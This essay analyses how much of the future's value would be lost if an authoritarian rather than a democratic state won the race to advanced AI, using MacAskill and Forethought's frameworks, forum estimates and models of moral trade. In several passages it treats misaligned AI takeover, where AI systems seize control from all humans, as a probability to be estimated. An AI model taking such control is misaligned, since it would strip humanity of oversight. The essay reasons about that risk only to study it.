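# How much long-run value would be lost if an authoritarian state, not a democratic one, won the race to advanced AI

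## What is being estimated, and on what scale

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. Because the United States is a democracy and China is a one-party state, people who write about AI policy often describe this as a race between two kinds of regime. Many of them want the democracy to win, and some say it should accept a higher risk of an AI disaster if slowing down would let the authoritarian state win.

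That last step assumes that an authoritarian victory would be so bad that preventing it justifies the extra risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness (2024). He argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race for it "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Summary of Situational Awareness* paraphrases him as saying that a Chinese lead could make possible a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. *China Derangement Syndrome* collects similar statements, including the investor Marc Andreessen's warning of a "much darker Chinese vision" and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's contrast between a future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. The estimate, like Altman's contrast,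 concerns authoritarian states in general, whereas Andreessen's warning is about China, which is one case.

Neither man quantifies the loss. "Much worse" could mean that the future loses a tenth of its value or nine tenths, and those losses justify very different amounts of risk.

### The quantities

Long-run value means how good the whole future is, including any spread into space, according to a stated theory of what is good. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by William MacAskill, partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, uses a scale on which extinction with no worthwhile successor scores 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. Scores in between are defined by gambles between those two outcomes. For example, a future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

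On that scale, V_D is the expected long-run value if a democratic state wins the race, and V_A is the expected value if an authoritarian state does. Winning here means getting far enough ahead in advanced AI to have decisive influence over the future. Two numbers then express the difference:

- the absolute gap, G = V_D − V_A, in shares of the best feasible future;
- the proportional loss, L = G / V_D, the share of the democratic winner's expected value that disappears.

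If V_D is 0.10 and V_A is 0.04, the loss is 6 percentage points, or 60% of V_D. Both figures are correct, but readers could mistake them for answers to different questions.

### What has to be true first

V_D and V_A are both defined on the assumption that someone can control the AI. *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay, rejects this assumption. It argues that AI developers are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it, so the contest is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes. This objection does not change L, but it lowers the probability that L matters, which can weaken the case for racing as much as a smaller L would.

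The lead also has to be decisive. *Beating China to ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) assumes AI that is fully aligned with at least one human and considers a range of political outcomes, including one in which several projects reach about the same level and being first brings no lasting advantage. It concludes with only a minor preference for an American win. A commenter in the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* (x risk is existential risk) adds that few people ever choose between AI in America and AI in China, and that the realistic choice is closer to one between an American lead of 6 to 12 months and a lead of 3 to 6 months. A policy that lengthens the lead by a few months therefore secures only a fraction of G, equal to G times the resulting change in the probability that the democratic state ends up on top.

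Both expectations exclude misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from all humans. They still include a government using obedient AI to take over the world, which is the main thing people fear from an authoritarian winner, and V_A has to count it. The same thread shows why the exclusion is necessary. One participant reports hearing the same person object to a Chinese lead on one occasion because it raised the chance of AI takeover, and on another because Chinese values would make the future worse. Another participant attributes perhaps two fifths of the badness to higher takeover risk and three fifths to a worse future without a takeover. Only the second part belongs in L. Anyone who includes the first part in L and also adds a separate penalty for authoritarian developers' weaker safety work counts the takeover risk twice.

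The type of regime that wins can affect the value of a very long future only if its effects last. This usually means lock-in, where values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Suppose L would be 60% with lock-in and zero without it, since an authoritarian winner that later liberalised might end up in the same place as a democratic one. If lock-in has a probability of one half and V_D is the same either way, L is 30% overall.

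### Surviving, and what survival is worth

MacAskill's series rests on a split that puts the two halves of the racing argument into separate terms. The formal version, in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), published by the research organisation behind the essays, is a product:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to guarantee a future of nearly zero value, meaning within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%. Removing every risk of catastrophe would then raise S by 20 percentage points, which at an F of 10% gains 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10%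 to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe.

The winner's regime type mainly affects F, while haste mainly affects S, because developers in a hurry have less time to make their systems safe. Racing therefore gives up some S in the hope of a better F. In the model, this trade can be worthwhile if F is low and the choice of winner changes it a lot, so someone who cares a great deal about AI catastrophe could still coherently accept it. The later break-even calculation depends on this trade-off.

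V_D and V_A are similar to F, but they include outcomes that F excludes. Under Forethought's threshold, a permanent tyranny that achieved less than a thousandth of the best feasible value would count as a failure to survive, so it would be excluded from F but included in V_A. V_D and V_A also include extinction from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic after the race is over. Using an estimate of F for V_A without adjustment would make an authoritarian victory look better than it is, because the estimate would omit the worst tyrannies.

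S and F may also be correlated. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Expected F is 10%. But someone who learns that they have just averted a catastrophe should be 95% confident that they live in the badly run world, which lowers their expected F to 1.9%. A similar problem can distort the comparison between winners. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* points out that a Chinese victory is more likely when the race is close, and close races are probably more dangerous whoever wins. L should measure only the effect of changing the winner, with everything else held fixed. Comparing the average world where an authoritarian state wins with the average world where a democracy wins also picks up the effect of how close the race was.

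### Points or percentages

The earlier pair of values, 0.10 and 0.04, has the same gap (G) as an optimist's pair, 0.90 and 0.84. Both gaps are 6 points, but the loss (L) is 60% in the first pair and under 7% in the second. G is the useful figure for deciding how to divide money between projects that improve the future, since other projects also yield gains in points. L is the useful figure for weighing an authoritarian victory against a chance of losing everything. Halving both V_D and V_A would not change that second choice, because the value at risk and the value to be gained would shrink by the same proportion.

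One weakness of L, which G doesn't share, is that it depends on where zero is set. Forethought measures value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, and considers the possibility that alien civilisations would otherwise settle the same region of space. Suppose they would have produced a value of 0.02 from the resources that humans take. Subtracting this from 0.10 and 0.04 leaves 0.08 and 0.02, so G is still 6 points, but L rises from 60% to 75%.

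It also matters that L is a ratio of two averages. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may work like a product of several factors, such as how society treats digital minds and how it divides up space, so that one bad mistake destroys most of the value. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is only about 0.03. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarised this argument on a forum, where the researcher Carl Shulman replied that if value is so fragile, fixing one factor still leaves the others wrong. He argued that the worlds that deserve attention are those where things would otherwise go right, and gave preventing a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship" as an example of what is worth doing in them.

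An example shows how much his point affects L. Suppose there is a 90% chance that value is so fragile that either winner would reach only 0.001, and a 10% chance that a democratic winner would reach 0.8 and an authoritarian one 0.2. Then V_D is 0.081, V_A is 0.021, and L is 74%, because nearly all the expected value comes from the 10% case. So a person can think that the winner's regime type will probably be irrelevant and still have to accept a high L.

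### How the theory of value moves the number

So far we have stipulated the values. Suppose now that the facts are also settled, and that an authoritarian winner would put 1% of all reachable resources to good use, a democratic winner would put 10% to good use, and the rest would go to things of no value. How much value would be lost if the authoritarian state won?

If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, V_D is 0.10, V_A is 0.01 and L is 90%. But many people think that beyond some point more of the same good things adds little value. A simple formula for this is v = r / (r + k), where r is the share of resources put to good use and k is the share at which value reaches half its ceiling. With k at 0.001, V_A is about 0.91 and V_D is about 0.99, so L is about 8%. The table varies k while keeping each future's r the same, with each curve rescaled so that full use of all resources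 has a value of 1.

| Theory of value | V_D | V_A | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | 0.10 | 0.01 | 9 points | 90% |
| Saturating, k = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 45 points | 82% |
| Saturating, k = 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 41 points | 45% |
| Saturating, k = 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 8 points | 8% |
| Saturating, k = 0.000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 points | 0.01% |

The assumptions about the governments are the same in every row. L falls from each row to the next, while G rises steeply and then falls. A person who moves from a linear theory to a mildly saturating one should therefore raise their estimate of the gap and lower their estimate of the loss.

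The 90% in the first row depends on the assumption that resources outside the well-used share produce nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend something close to this. They think the best uses of matter and energy yield far more value per unit than almost all others, in the way that a few cities or books account for much of the total population or readership. If ordinary uses were a tenth as valuable as the best ones, V_D would be 0.19, V_A would be 0.109, and L would be 43%.

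Which row of the table is right depends partly on whether value has an upper limit, which is how Moorhouse and MacAskill divide theories in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in the series. The most plausible unbounded theory is linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so on this theory an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On a bounded theory, value has a ceiling, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded theories still do not support the lower rows.

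Saturation requires a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes. A theory that instead caps the value of the entire universe behaves in practice like a linear one. The universe is so large, and probably holds so much other life, that everything humans do adds only a tiny amount to the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a tiny interval.

L also depends on how the theory combines good and bad things. One way is to total the goods and the bads separately, cap each total, and add the results. Suppose a civilisation spans all 10^22 reachable stars, and one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the cap on goods, which is set at 1. If the theory treats goods and bads symmetrically, one star system of misery subtracts 0.5, although it is only one part in 10^22 of the civilisation. Goods are at their cap whoever wins, so L depends entirely on how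 much suffering remains. If a democratic future contains one star system of misery and an authoritarian future contains nine, the same saturating curve gives a V_D of 0.5 and a V_A of 0.1, so L is 80% even though the theory is bounded.

The other way is to subtract bads from goods first and then apply the limit. This does give the low L in the lower rows, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it implausible for two reasons. First, a tiny change in the balance between a million galaxies of good and a million of bad could move the future from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal. Second, any theory that caps the difference humanity makes, however it adds up good and bad, can rank one option above another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total goodness.

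Moorhouse and MacAskill make a strong case against being confident in 8%, but a weaker one for 90%, because the linear theory also has an awkward result. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, living at peace on or near a restored Earth. On a linear theory, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than the certainty of that utopia. Most people will find this harder to accept than an oddity involving a million galaxies, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions favour the utopia.

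### Averaging over theories

A reader who is unsure whether to use the linear theory or the saturating one with k at 0.001 might give each half the weight and average their scores from the table. V_D is then 0.55, V_A is 0.46, and L is 16%.

That average scores extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on both theories, which assumes that the distance between them is equally important on both. Nothing in either theory supports that assumption. MacAskill, in his reply to Shulman, wrote that normalising in this way "would be a big mistake", and that it seems natural only because of the notation. *No Easy Eutopia* explains why with an example. In the 1920s astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the 0-to-1 method would have had to respond by giving the linear theory less than a billionth of its former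 weight in choices of a fixed size, which is absurd, because learning that the universe is bigger is no reason to ignore the theory on which size matters.

If the stakes are instead a hundred times larger on the linear theory than on the saturating one, the same 50% credence in each theory gives an L of 83%. Moorhouse and MacAskill tried several methods on a choice between a safe option and a bold one. The safe option had a 90% chance of common-sense utopia. The bold one had a 70% chance of a near-ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The bold option was far worse than extinction under the 0-to-1 method. The two options were almost equal when the theories were equalised by the spread of values they assign to outcomes. The bold option was clearly better when the theories were compared pair by pair, according to what they have in common. Moorhouse and MacAskill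 call the subject "very thorny" and draw no firm conclusion, but both of the methods they find most plausible give the unbounded theory more weight than the 0-to-1 method does.

The scale from 0 to 1 is therefore reliable only within a single theory of value. A figure for L given without a theory could correspond to almost any entry in the last column of the table.

### Democracy for its own sake

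Under all of these theories, value depends on what people end up with. Many people also think that self-government and individual rights are good in themselves, so that people living under a dictator lack something valuable even if they are content. MacAskill's series does not discuss whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process, and estimates that use his framework also leave this question out.

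This omission can change L substantially. Suppose that a legitimate political order makes up a fifth of the value of the best feasible future, and that a democratic winner provides it in full while an authoritarian winner provides none of it. Suppose also that everything else still scores 0.10 under the democratic winner and 0.04 under the authoritarian one. V_D then rises to 0.28, V_A falls to about 0.03, and L rises from 60% to 89%. A modest weight on democracy has a big effect here because both futures score so low on everything else.

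However, a democracy that used a decisive lead to direct the rest of the world would govern billions of people who had no vote in it. On most accounts of why democracy is valuable, such a state would provide only part of that value, so crediting it with the full fifth is generous.

Valuing rights also limits what a government may do, and L does not measure those limits. MacAskill notes that a person can judge that a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to impose it on others. A high L would make racing a more attractive gamble, but it would not show that a state is entitled to take that gamble for everyone.

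### Futures worse than nothing

Some futures, especially those with vast suffering, would be worse than an empty one. If V_A is −0.05 and V_D is 0.10, the gap is 15 points and L is 150%. Any L above 100% means that extinction would be better than an authoritarian victory, which is the most extreme version of the case for racing.

A small chance of a very bad authoritarian future can be enough to produce such a figure. On theories that limit how good a future can be but not how bad, the worst feasible future can be thousands of times as bad as the best is good. One worked example in *No Easy Eutopia* gives it a value of −10,000. If an authoritarian future has a 1% chance of being worth only −10 and is otherwise worth 0.04, V_A is −0.06 and L is 160%. MacAskill tentatively takes a milder view, giving bads roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods and expecting missed opportunities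 to be more common than deliberate harm.

The same arithmetic applies to the democratic winner, though people often apply it only to the authoritarian one. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* accepts that fear of astronomical suffering under the Chinese Communist Party is legitimate, but does not expect an all-powerful American government to "look pretty either". Digital minds that can suffer could be property under elected governments as easily as under unelected ones. If V_D also contains a 1% chance of −10, it drops from 0.10 to roughly zero. L, which has V_D in its denominator, then becomes very large or changes sign and is no longer informative. When V_D is near zero, only G is usable, and it depends on how much more likely one kind of regime is than the other to produce suffering on that scale.

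## Numbers that researchers have put on the difference

Almost nobody has published a figure for V_D, V_A or the difference between them, and no one appears to have polled AI researchers for one. The closest things to estimates come from a handful of people posting on online forums since 2024, plus MacAskill's estimate of what the future is worth whoever wins. Only one of these people gave separate values for the two winners.

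The forum writers compare China with the United States, and most of them do not argue that their figures apply to authoritarian and democratic states in general.

### Dividing up the harm

In the forum thread on Chinese victory and existential risk, one participant called the harm "somewhat evenly split" and attributed two fifths of it to takeover risk and three fifths to a worse future, with a question mark after the fractions. These are shares of the total harm, not estimates of its size. To get L from them, we also need the probability of takeover under each winner.

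Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of takeover is 40% if the democratic state wins and 50% if the authoritarian state wins. (Risks of this size are not unusual in the discussion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests in the same thread that a developer spending about 5% more than its commercial interest requires might still face a 50% risk.) Count a takeover as worth 0, and set V_D at 1 for convenience, since L depends only on the ratio of the two values. A democratic win then has an expected value of 0.6, and an authoritarian win has an expected value of 0.5 × (1 − L). The difference between them is

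0.6 − 0.5 × (1 − L) = 0.1 + 0.5L

The 0.1 comes from the extra takeover risk and the 0.5L from the worse future. If their ratio is 2:3, then 0.5L is 0.15, so L is 30%.

The general formula for this split is L = 1.5 × (p_A − p_D) / (1 − p_A), where p_D is the takeover risk if the democratic state wins and p_A is the takeover risk if the authoritarian state wins. The table shows the results for other illustrative risks.

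| Takeover risk, democratic winner | Takeover risk, authoritarian winner | L implied by a 2:3 split |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 3% |
| 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 65% | 107% |

So the same split is compatible with both a trivial loss and a future worse than extinction. Someone who accepts the split and thinks the winner hardly affects takeover risk must also think L is small. Someone who accepts the split but thinks authoritarian developers are far more reckless must accept a very large L, which they may not have intended.

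The result also depends on the order of the calculation. The version above raises the takeover risk first and then lowers the value of the future. Reversing the order makes the two parts 0.6L and 0.1 × (1 − L), and L comes out at 20% instead of 30%. Neither order is more correct, and someone giving a rough split from intuition probably has neither in mind. Reading "somewhat evenly split" as exactly half and half makes L 20% in the first order and 14% in the second.

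Other participants weighted the two parts differently. One wrote that the people they had heard call a Chinese victory worse were mainly worried that the far future would be less valuable. Another put somewhat more weight on safety, because a larger American lead would give the United States time for safety work without an international agreement. That participant thought both reasons were substantial and would not have been surprised to reverse the ranking six months later. The participant who had noticed people switching reasons between conversations suspected that they choose whichever reason will persuade the listener. If so, the weights people state may partly depend on whom they are talking to.

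An earlier discussion linked from that thread adds few numbers. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work about as well as people) would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than under the US government. The highest-rated of the 87 comments cites censorship in China and stronger checks on power in the United States, but does not estimate how much either would change the value of the future.

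One commenter there expects the Chinese government to share the wealth from AI more equally, and considers that at least 100 times more important than American free speech. Another, Mitchell Porter, argues that superintelligence would be so much more powerful than humans that differences between political systems "diminish to almost nothing". He thinks a country's culture and the psychology of individuals could matter more. On his view, L for regime types would be close to zero, though the choice between two particular countries might still matter.

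### Separate values for the two winners

The only explicit pair of values comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that a pseudonymous forum author built in 2024. Such a simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The author assigned 0 to extinction and 1 to the average future in which an international consortium, under no time pressure, builds the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

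On this scale, futures in which the United States wins a race and its AI is aligned have a mean value of 0.95. The mean is 0.80 if China wins and its AI is aligned, so L is 16%. The author gave 0.85 to a future in which the United States drops out and China builds the technology without a race, which is a loss of 11% compared with an American victory in a race.

G, the gap between an American and a Chinese victory, is harder to work out because the consortium's future is not the best feasible one. The author says it might not even be acceptable. If that future were worth 0.10 on Forethought's scale, G would be 1.5 percentage points and L would still be 16%.

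The author gives several reasons for such a small difference:

- Most of the future's value lies in settling the reachable universe after a long period of reflection, and nearly all governments would handle this badly.
- There is a 35% chance that the Americans in control of the AI would stop listening to the public and take all power for themselves.
- Ordinary life in China does not seem that bad, and the author would not give up 10% of their lifespan to avoid a life like it.
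- The winner of a past struggle may leave few traces in the long run. The author quotes a remark asking whether a visitor to Europe today would notice if Carthage had beaten Rome.

A commenter replied to the last point that we probably would notice if Carthage had won and then built a superhuman AI with Carthaginian values. This is a good objection because the fact that old regimes faded is evidence for a low L only if AI doesn't stop regimes from fading. People worry about an authoritarian winner largely because AI might do that.

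The 35% also fits poorly with the rest of the model. If an American future after such a seizure of power is as good as a Chinese-led one, at 0.80, then a United States that stayed democratic would have to be worth about 1.03 for the American average to be 0.95. That is slightly more than the consortium's future. Compared with a United States that stayed democratic, the loss from an authoritarian victory is 22%.

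The estimates for the worst outcomes have a similar problem. The author used normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.50 for Chinese-led futures and 0.25 for American-led ones, but admitted to not knowing a good way to choose these settings. They imply a 5.5% chance that a Chinese-led future is worse than extinction, against less than 1 in 10,000 for an American-led one. But if 35% of American victories end in a seizure of power, and those futures carry the same 5.5% risk, the American figure should be nearly 2%.

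The model also includes the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, with a mean of 10% if the United States wins the race and 20% if China does. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe reduces the two values to 0.855 and 0.64. Between 56% and 63% of the difference comes from the worse future, depending on the order of the calculation, which is close to the three fifths in the forum thread. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the author later explained that the catastrophe probabilities were meant to represent the median reader and that their own estimate was around 60%.

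One critic objected that a model with so many arbitrary inputs offers false precision, and that the author might as well have just ranked the outcomes. The author answered that calculating an expected value requires knowing how good each outcome is and how likely it is, as well as the ranking. The author is right about L, because ranking the two winners shows only whether L is positive or negative. Another commenter endorsed assigning zero value to every outcome of a race, whoever wins. Those zeros reflect an expectation that AI will destroy everyone. L assumes that it won't, so the zeros carry no information about L.

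### What the future is worth whoever wins

MacAskill has published estimates of the future's expected value given survival, but not of how that value depends on who wins the race. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he estimated in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that it was less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of new arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis.

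These figures are averages over possible winners, which limits how large G can be. The table shows the possible pairs of V_D and V_A if the average is 7.5%, the democratic state has a 70% chance of winning, and one side wins decisively. The calculation treats V_D and V_A as values given survival and ignores the tyrannies that Forethought counts as failures to survive.

| L | V_D | V_A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
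| 10% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 4.4 points |
| 90% | 10.3% | 1.0% | 9.2 points |
| 100% | 10.7% | 0% | 10.7 points |

If an authoritarian future is no worse than an empty one, the gap cannot be more than about 11 points. With MacAskill's earlier estimate of under 1%, the limit would have been about 1.4 points. In either case, the loss, L, can be anything from 0 to 100%. The "5% to 10%" figure therefore doesn't mean that the winner makes little difference, because a small gap can still be a large loss.

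MacAskill's reasons for becoming more hopeful may be more informative than the revised figure, because they may apply mainly to worlds where many people have a say. One of the essay's main arguments is that people with good values, even if a minority, could get much of what they want by bargaining with others. Forethought also warns that concentrated power makes this less likely, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. In an extreme case, if both futures were worth 1% before the revision and the new arguments raised only the democratic one, to 10%, L would have gone from zero to 90%.

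Forethought reports that a surprising number of the essay's early readers thought most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, work out what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching a mostly great future, and L could be small. The essay rejects this view and gives no count of the readers who held it, but their disagreement shows that people who know this literature well differ on more than the exact size of the loss.

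### Verdicts without numbers

The most detailed assessment of a Chinese-led future is OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (October 2025). He tentatively expects the average person in such a future to have fairly high welfare, perhaps higher than many pessimistic accounts suggest, but thinks most of the possible value would be lost.

His case for high welfare is that superintelligence might change how a regime governs. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and AI could make central planning efficient enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the Maoist campaign that ended in mass famine. OscarD also acknowledges that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control. Most of the lost value would come from less moral innovation, which he expects more from open societies than from the CCP.

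On OscarD's roughly utilitarian view, a contented civilisation can still waste nearly all of the universe's potential. On a linear theory of value, that waste far outweighs the welfare achieved. On a strongly saturating theory, the same forecast of fairly high welfare could mean that little is lost. OscarD notes that valuing democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake would make a Chinese-led future look considerably worse.

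His verdict does not give a value for L, because he does not say how much of the possible value an American-led future would achieve. With V_A at 0.04, a Chinese-led future misses most of the possible value whatever V_D is, but L is 20% if V_D is 0.05 and 90% if V_D is 0.40. He believes that the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be astronomical, which suggests an L closer to 90%, provided a democratic winner has a real chance of reaching the excellent future.

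The best-known dissent in the comments is from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about the long-term future for many years. He is "pretty torn" and may slightly prefer a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with the party, which would imply an L slightly below zero. He points out that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is, like OscarD's ethical views, far more common in the West. He also doubts that Western government would survive the arrival of advanced AI, and finds it frightening that Western subcultures might break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules. But he considers both futures incredibly risky, which matters more to him than his slight preference between them.

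A second commenter, Joseph Chu, thinks the strongest argument for a Chinese-led future is that a party that is at least nominally communist might share the wealth from AI widely. Under Western capitalism, he argues, the owners of AI companies could end up owning everything, leaving everyone else with an income the owners could cut off. He adds that the party might instead keep the benefits for itself. His argument depends on a ruling ideology, so it would not apply to an authoritarian state without one.

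In a separate exchange about concentrated power, one commenter put its probability close to 1 if China wins and lower if the United States does, but did not say how much lower. L depends heavily on that missing number. The other participant expected power to become concentrated in either case, and thought that a country with a decisive advantage would treat the rest of the world according to its own needs more than its national identity or history.

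### How far to trust these judgements

Nobody will ever be able to score an estimate of L the way election forecasts can be scored. The outcome lies in the distant future, and even an observer who lived to see it could not compare V_D with V_A, because at most one of the two winners will exist. Knowing a great deal about AI or Chinese politics may improve a person's estimates of particular steps in the argument, but there is no record showing that it improves estimates of the total.

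The people who answered were also self-selected. They use forums where many readers already worry about AI catastrophe and think about value on the scale of galaxies, and they read and reply to each other, so agreement among several of them counts for less than the same number of independent opinions. OscarD's essay had a score of 65 and Wei Dai's dissent had 57, but these scores don't reliably measure agreement, because people also vote for writing they find interesting.

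Most of them appear to write from democracies too, and some worry that this affects their judgement. OscarD begins by asking whether he supports the United States only because he has more friends there and finds its culture more familiar. A contributor to another discussion grew up in Hong Kong, had friends and family on both sides of the protests there, and now lives in Britain. This person gave no estimate but listed questions that anyone building a model would need to answer, such as whether AI systems would obey a constitution or a few individuals, and how firmly they would lock in their first instructions.

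This kind of bias could raise L if people overrate the system they know. It could also lower L, since people who live in a democracy see its failures every day and may know authoritarian rule mainly from reading about it. Asking more people in the same forums would not reveal which effect is larger. Some of the claims behind the estimates are easier to check. For example, evidence from the many autocracies that have existed could help test whether rulers loosen their control once they feel secure.

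## Models of how value depends on how many people hold power

Unlike those estimates, two simple models from the organisation behind MacAskill's essays explain how the number of people in charge would change what happens to distant galaxies. They calculate how well the future goes for a given number of powerholders, meaning people with a real say over how the future's resources are used. Neither gives a value for a type of government, so to get L from them, we also have to decide how many powerholders there would be if each kind of state won.

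### Minorities that want the distant galaxies

Both models rely on moral trade, the kind of bargaining that made MacAskill more hopeful, in which people with different values make a deal that each prefers to no deal. Suppose most powerholders want a comfortable, free society in the Milky Way and care little about anything beyond it, while a few utilitarians want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing life. Forethought argues that if the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. The utilitarians only need to be among the powerholders and be free to acquire the galaxies that the others barely value.

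Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this into a calculation with three kinds of powerholder:

- "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing life. The model assumes that this is the best use of it.
- "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
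- "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in nearby space and don't care what happens to the rest.

In the model, society auctions off space. The easygoers bid up prices near home, which leaves the distant galaxies cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources on average, the bodhisattvas get a share of B / (B + R), which is the model's measure of the future's value. If every powerholder is an easygoer, the value is zero.

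Let p be the chance that any one powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance that they are a rival, and suppose that the N powerholders are independent draws. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N. Otherwise at least one person wants the distant galaxies, and each person who wants them is a bodhisattva with probability p / (p + q). The bodhisattvas' expected share is therefore p / (p + q), however many such people there are. Putting the two parts together gives

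expected value = p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

Forethought illustrates the model with p and q both set to 1 in 10,000. A single ruler scores 0.01%, because the future has value only if that one person is a bodhisattva. A committee of seven scores 0.07%, 10,000 people score 43%, and a million score 50%. Adding more people beyond that makes the split between bodhisattvas and rivals more predictable but doesn't change the average split.

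If an authoritarian victory leaves seven powerholders and a democratic one leaves a million, L is 99.9%. As long as both regimes draw their powerholders from the same population, the factor p / (p + q) cancels out of L. L then depends only on the two numbers of powerholders and on p + q, the share of people who want distant galaxies for any purpose. It is therefore possible to calculate L, though not G, without knowing whether bodhisattvas or rivals are more common.

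### How much the guesses matter

No one has measured p. Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses: 0.1% to 50% of people would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those would have started from the right moral intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

L can fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on how common bodhisattvas and rivals are. If each makes up 1 in a million people, a committee of seven loses more than 99.99% of the value that a million people would achieve. If each makes up 1 in 4, the committee loses less than 1%, because seven people almost certainly include someone who wants the distant galaxies.

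The table compares a fixed rate of 1 in 10,000 with an uncertain rate. In the uncertain case, every order of magnitude between 1 in a million and 1 in 4 is equally likely, and rivals are still as common as bodhisattvas. In both cases, L compares each row with the case of a million powerholders.

| Powerholders | Value, fixed rate | L, fixed rate | Value, uncertain rate | L, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
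| 1 | 0.01% | 99.98% | 2% | 96% |
| 7 | 0.07% | 99.9% | 8% | 85% |
| 100 | 1% | 98% | 18% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 82% | 27% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 14% | 37% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Uncertainty about how common good values are lowers L for the smallest groups, because if good values are common, even a dictator has a fair chance of holding them. It raises L for a group of 10,000, which might be too small if good values are very rare.

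The number of rivals is just as uncertain, and it has a large effect on G. Forethought guessed in its 2025 essay on convergence and compromise that if 1 person in n is an altruist, altruists make up about 10 in n of the people whose preferences are linear in resources. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist and that all altruists are bodhisattvas. They would then be only 0.1% of the people who want distant galaxies, and about one person in ten would be a rival. A million powerholders would score 0.1% instead of 50%, and a committee of seven would score 0.05%. L would still be large, at 48%, but G would be only about 0.05 percentage points.

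### People who could ruin everything

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would wreck the future for everyone. Forethought considers people who might start a wasteful race through space, or set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe. In this version of the model a single "destroyer" reduces the value to zero. If d is the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer,

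expected value = p / (p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]

With p and q at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1 in a million, the value peaks at 48% when about 26,500 people hold power and falls to 18% when a million do. Forethought guesses that d is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and finds a peak at around 10,000 people.

A mass electorate is far beyond that peak. If every order of magnitude in the range for d is equally likely, 300 million powerholders score 0.07%, the same as a committee of seven, so L is zero. This result assumes that each of the 300 million could destroy everything alone, which a vote doesn't enable anyone to do. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that any individual will have that ability, because the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. It therefore gives this version less weight.

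Threats are harder to dismiss, because they don't require anyone to want destruction for its own sake. A powerholder who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. Forethought warns that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small amount of threats could cancel most of the gains from bargaining. For example, if 1% of resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did 50 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the harm would cancel the whole 50% that a million powerholders achieve. A lone dictator has no equals to threaten him, so this problem mainly lowers V_D.

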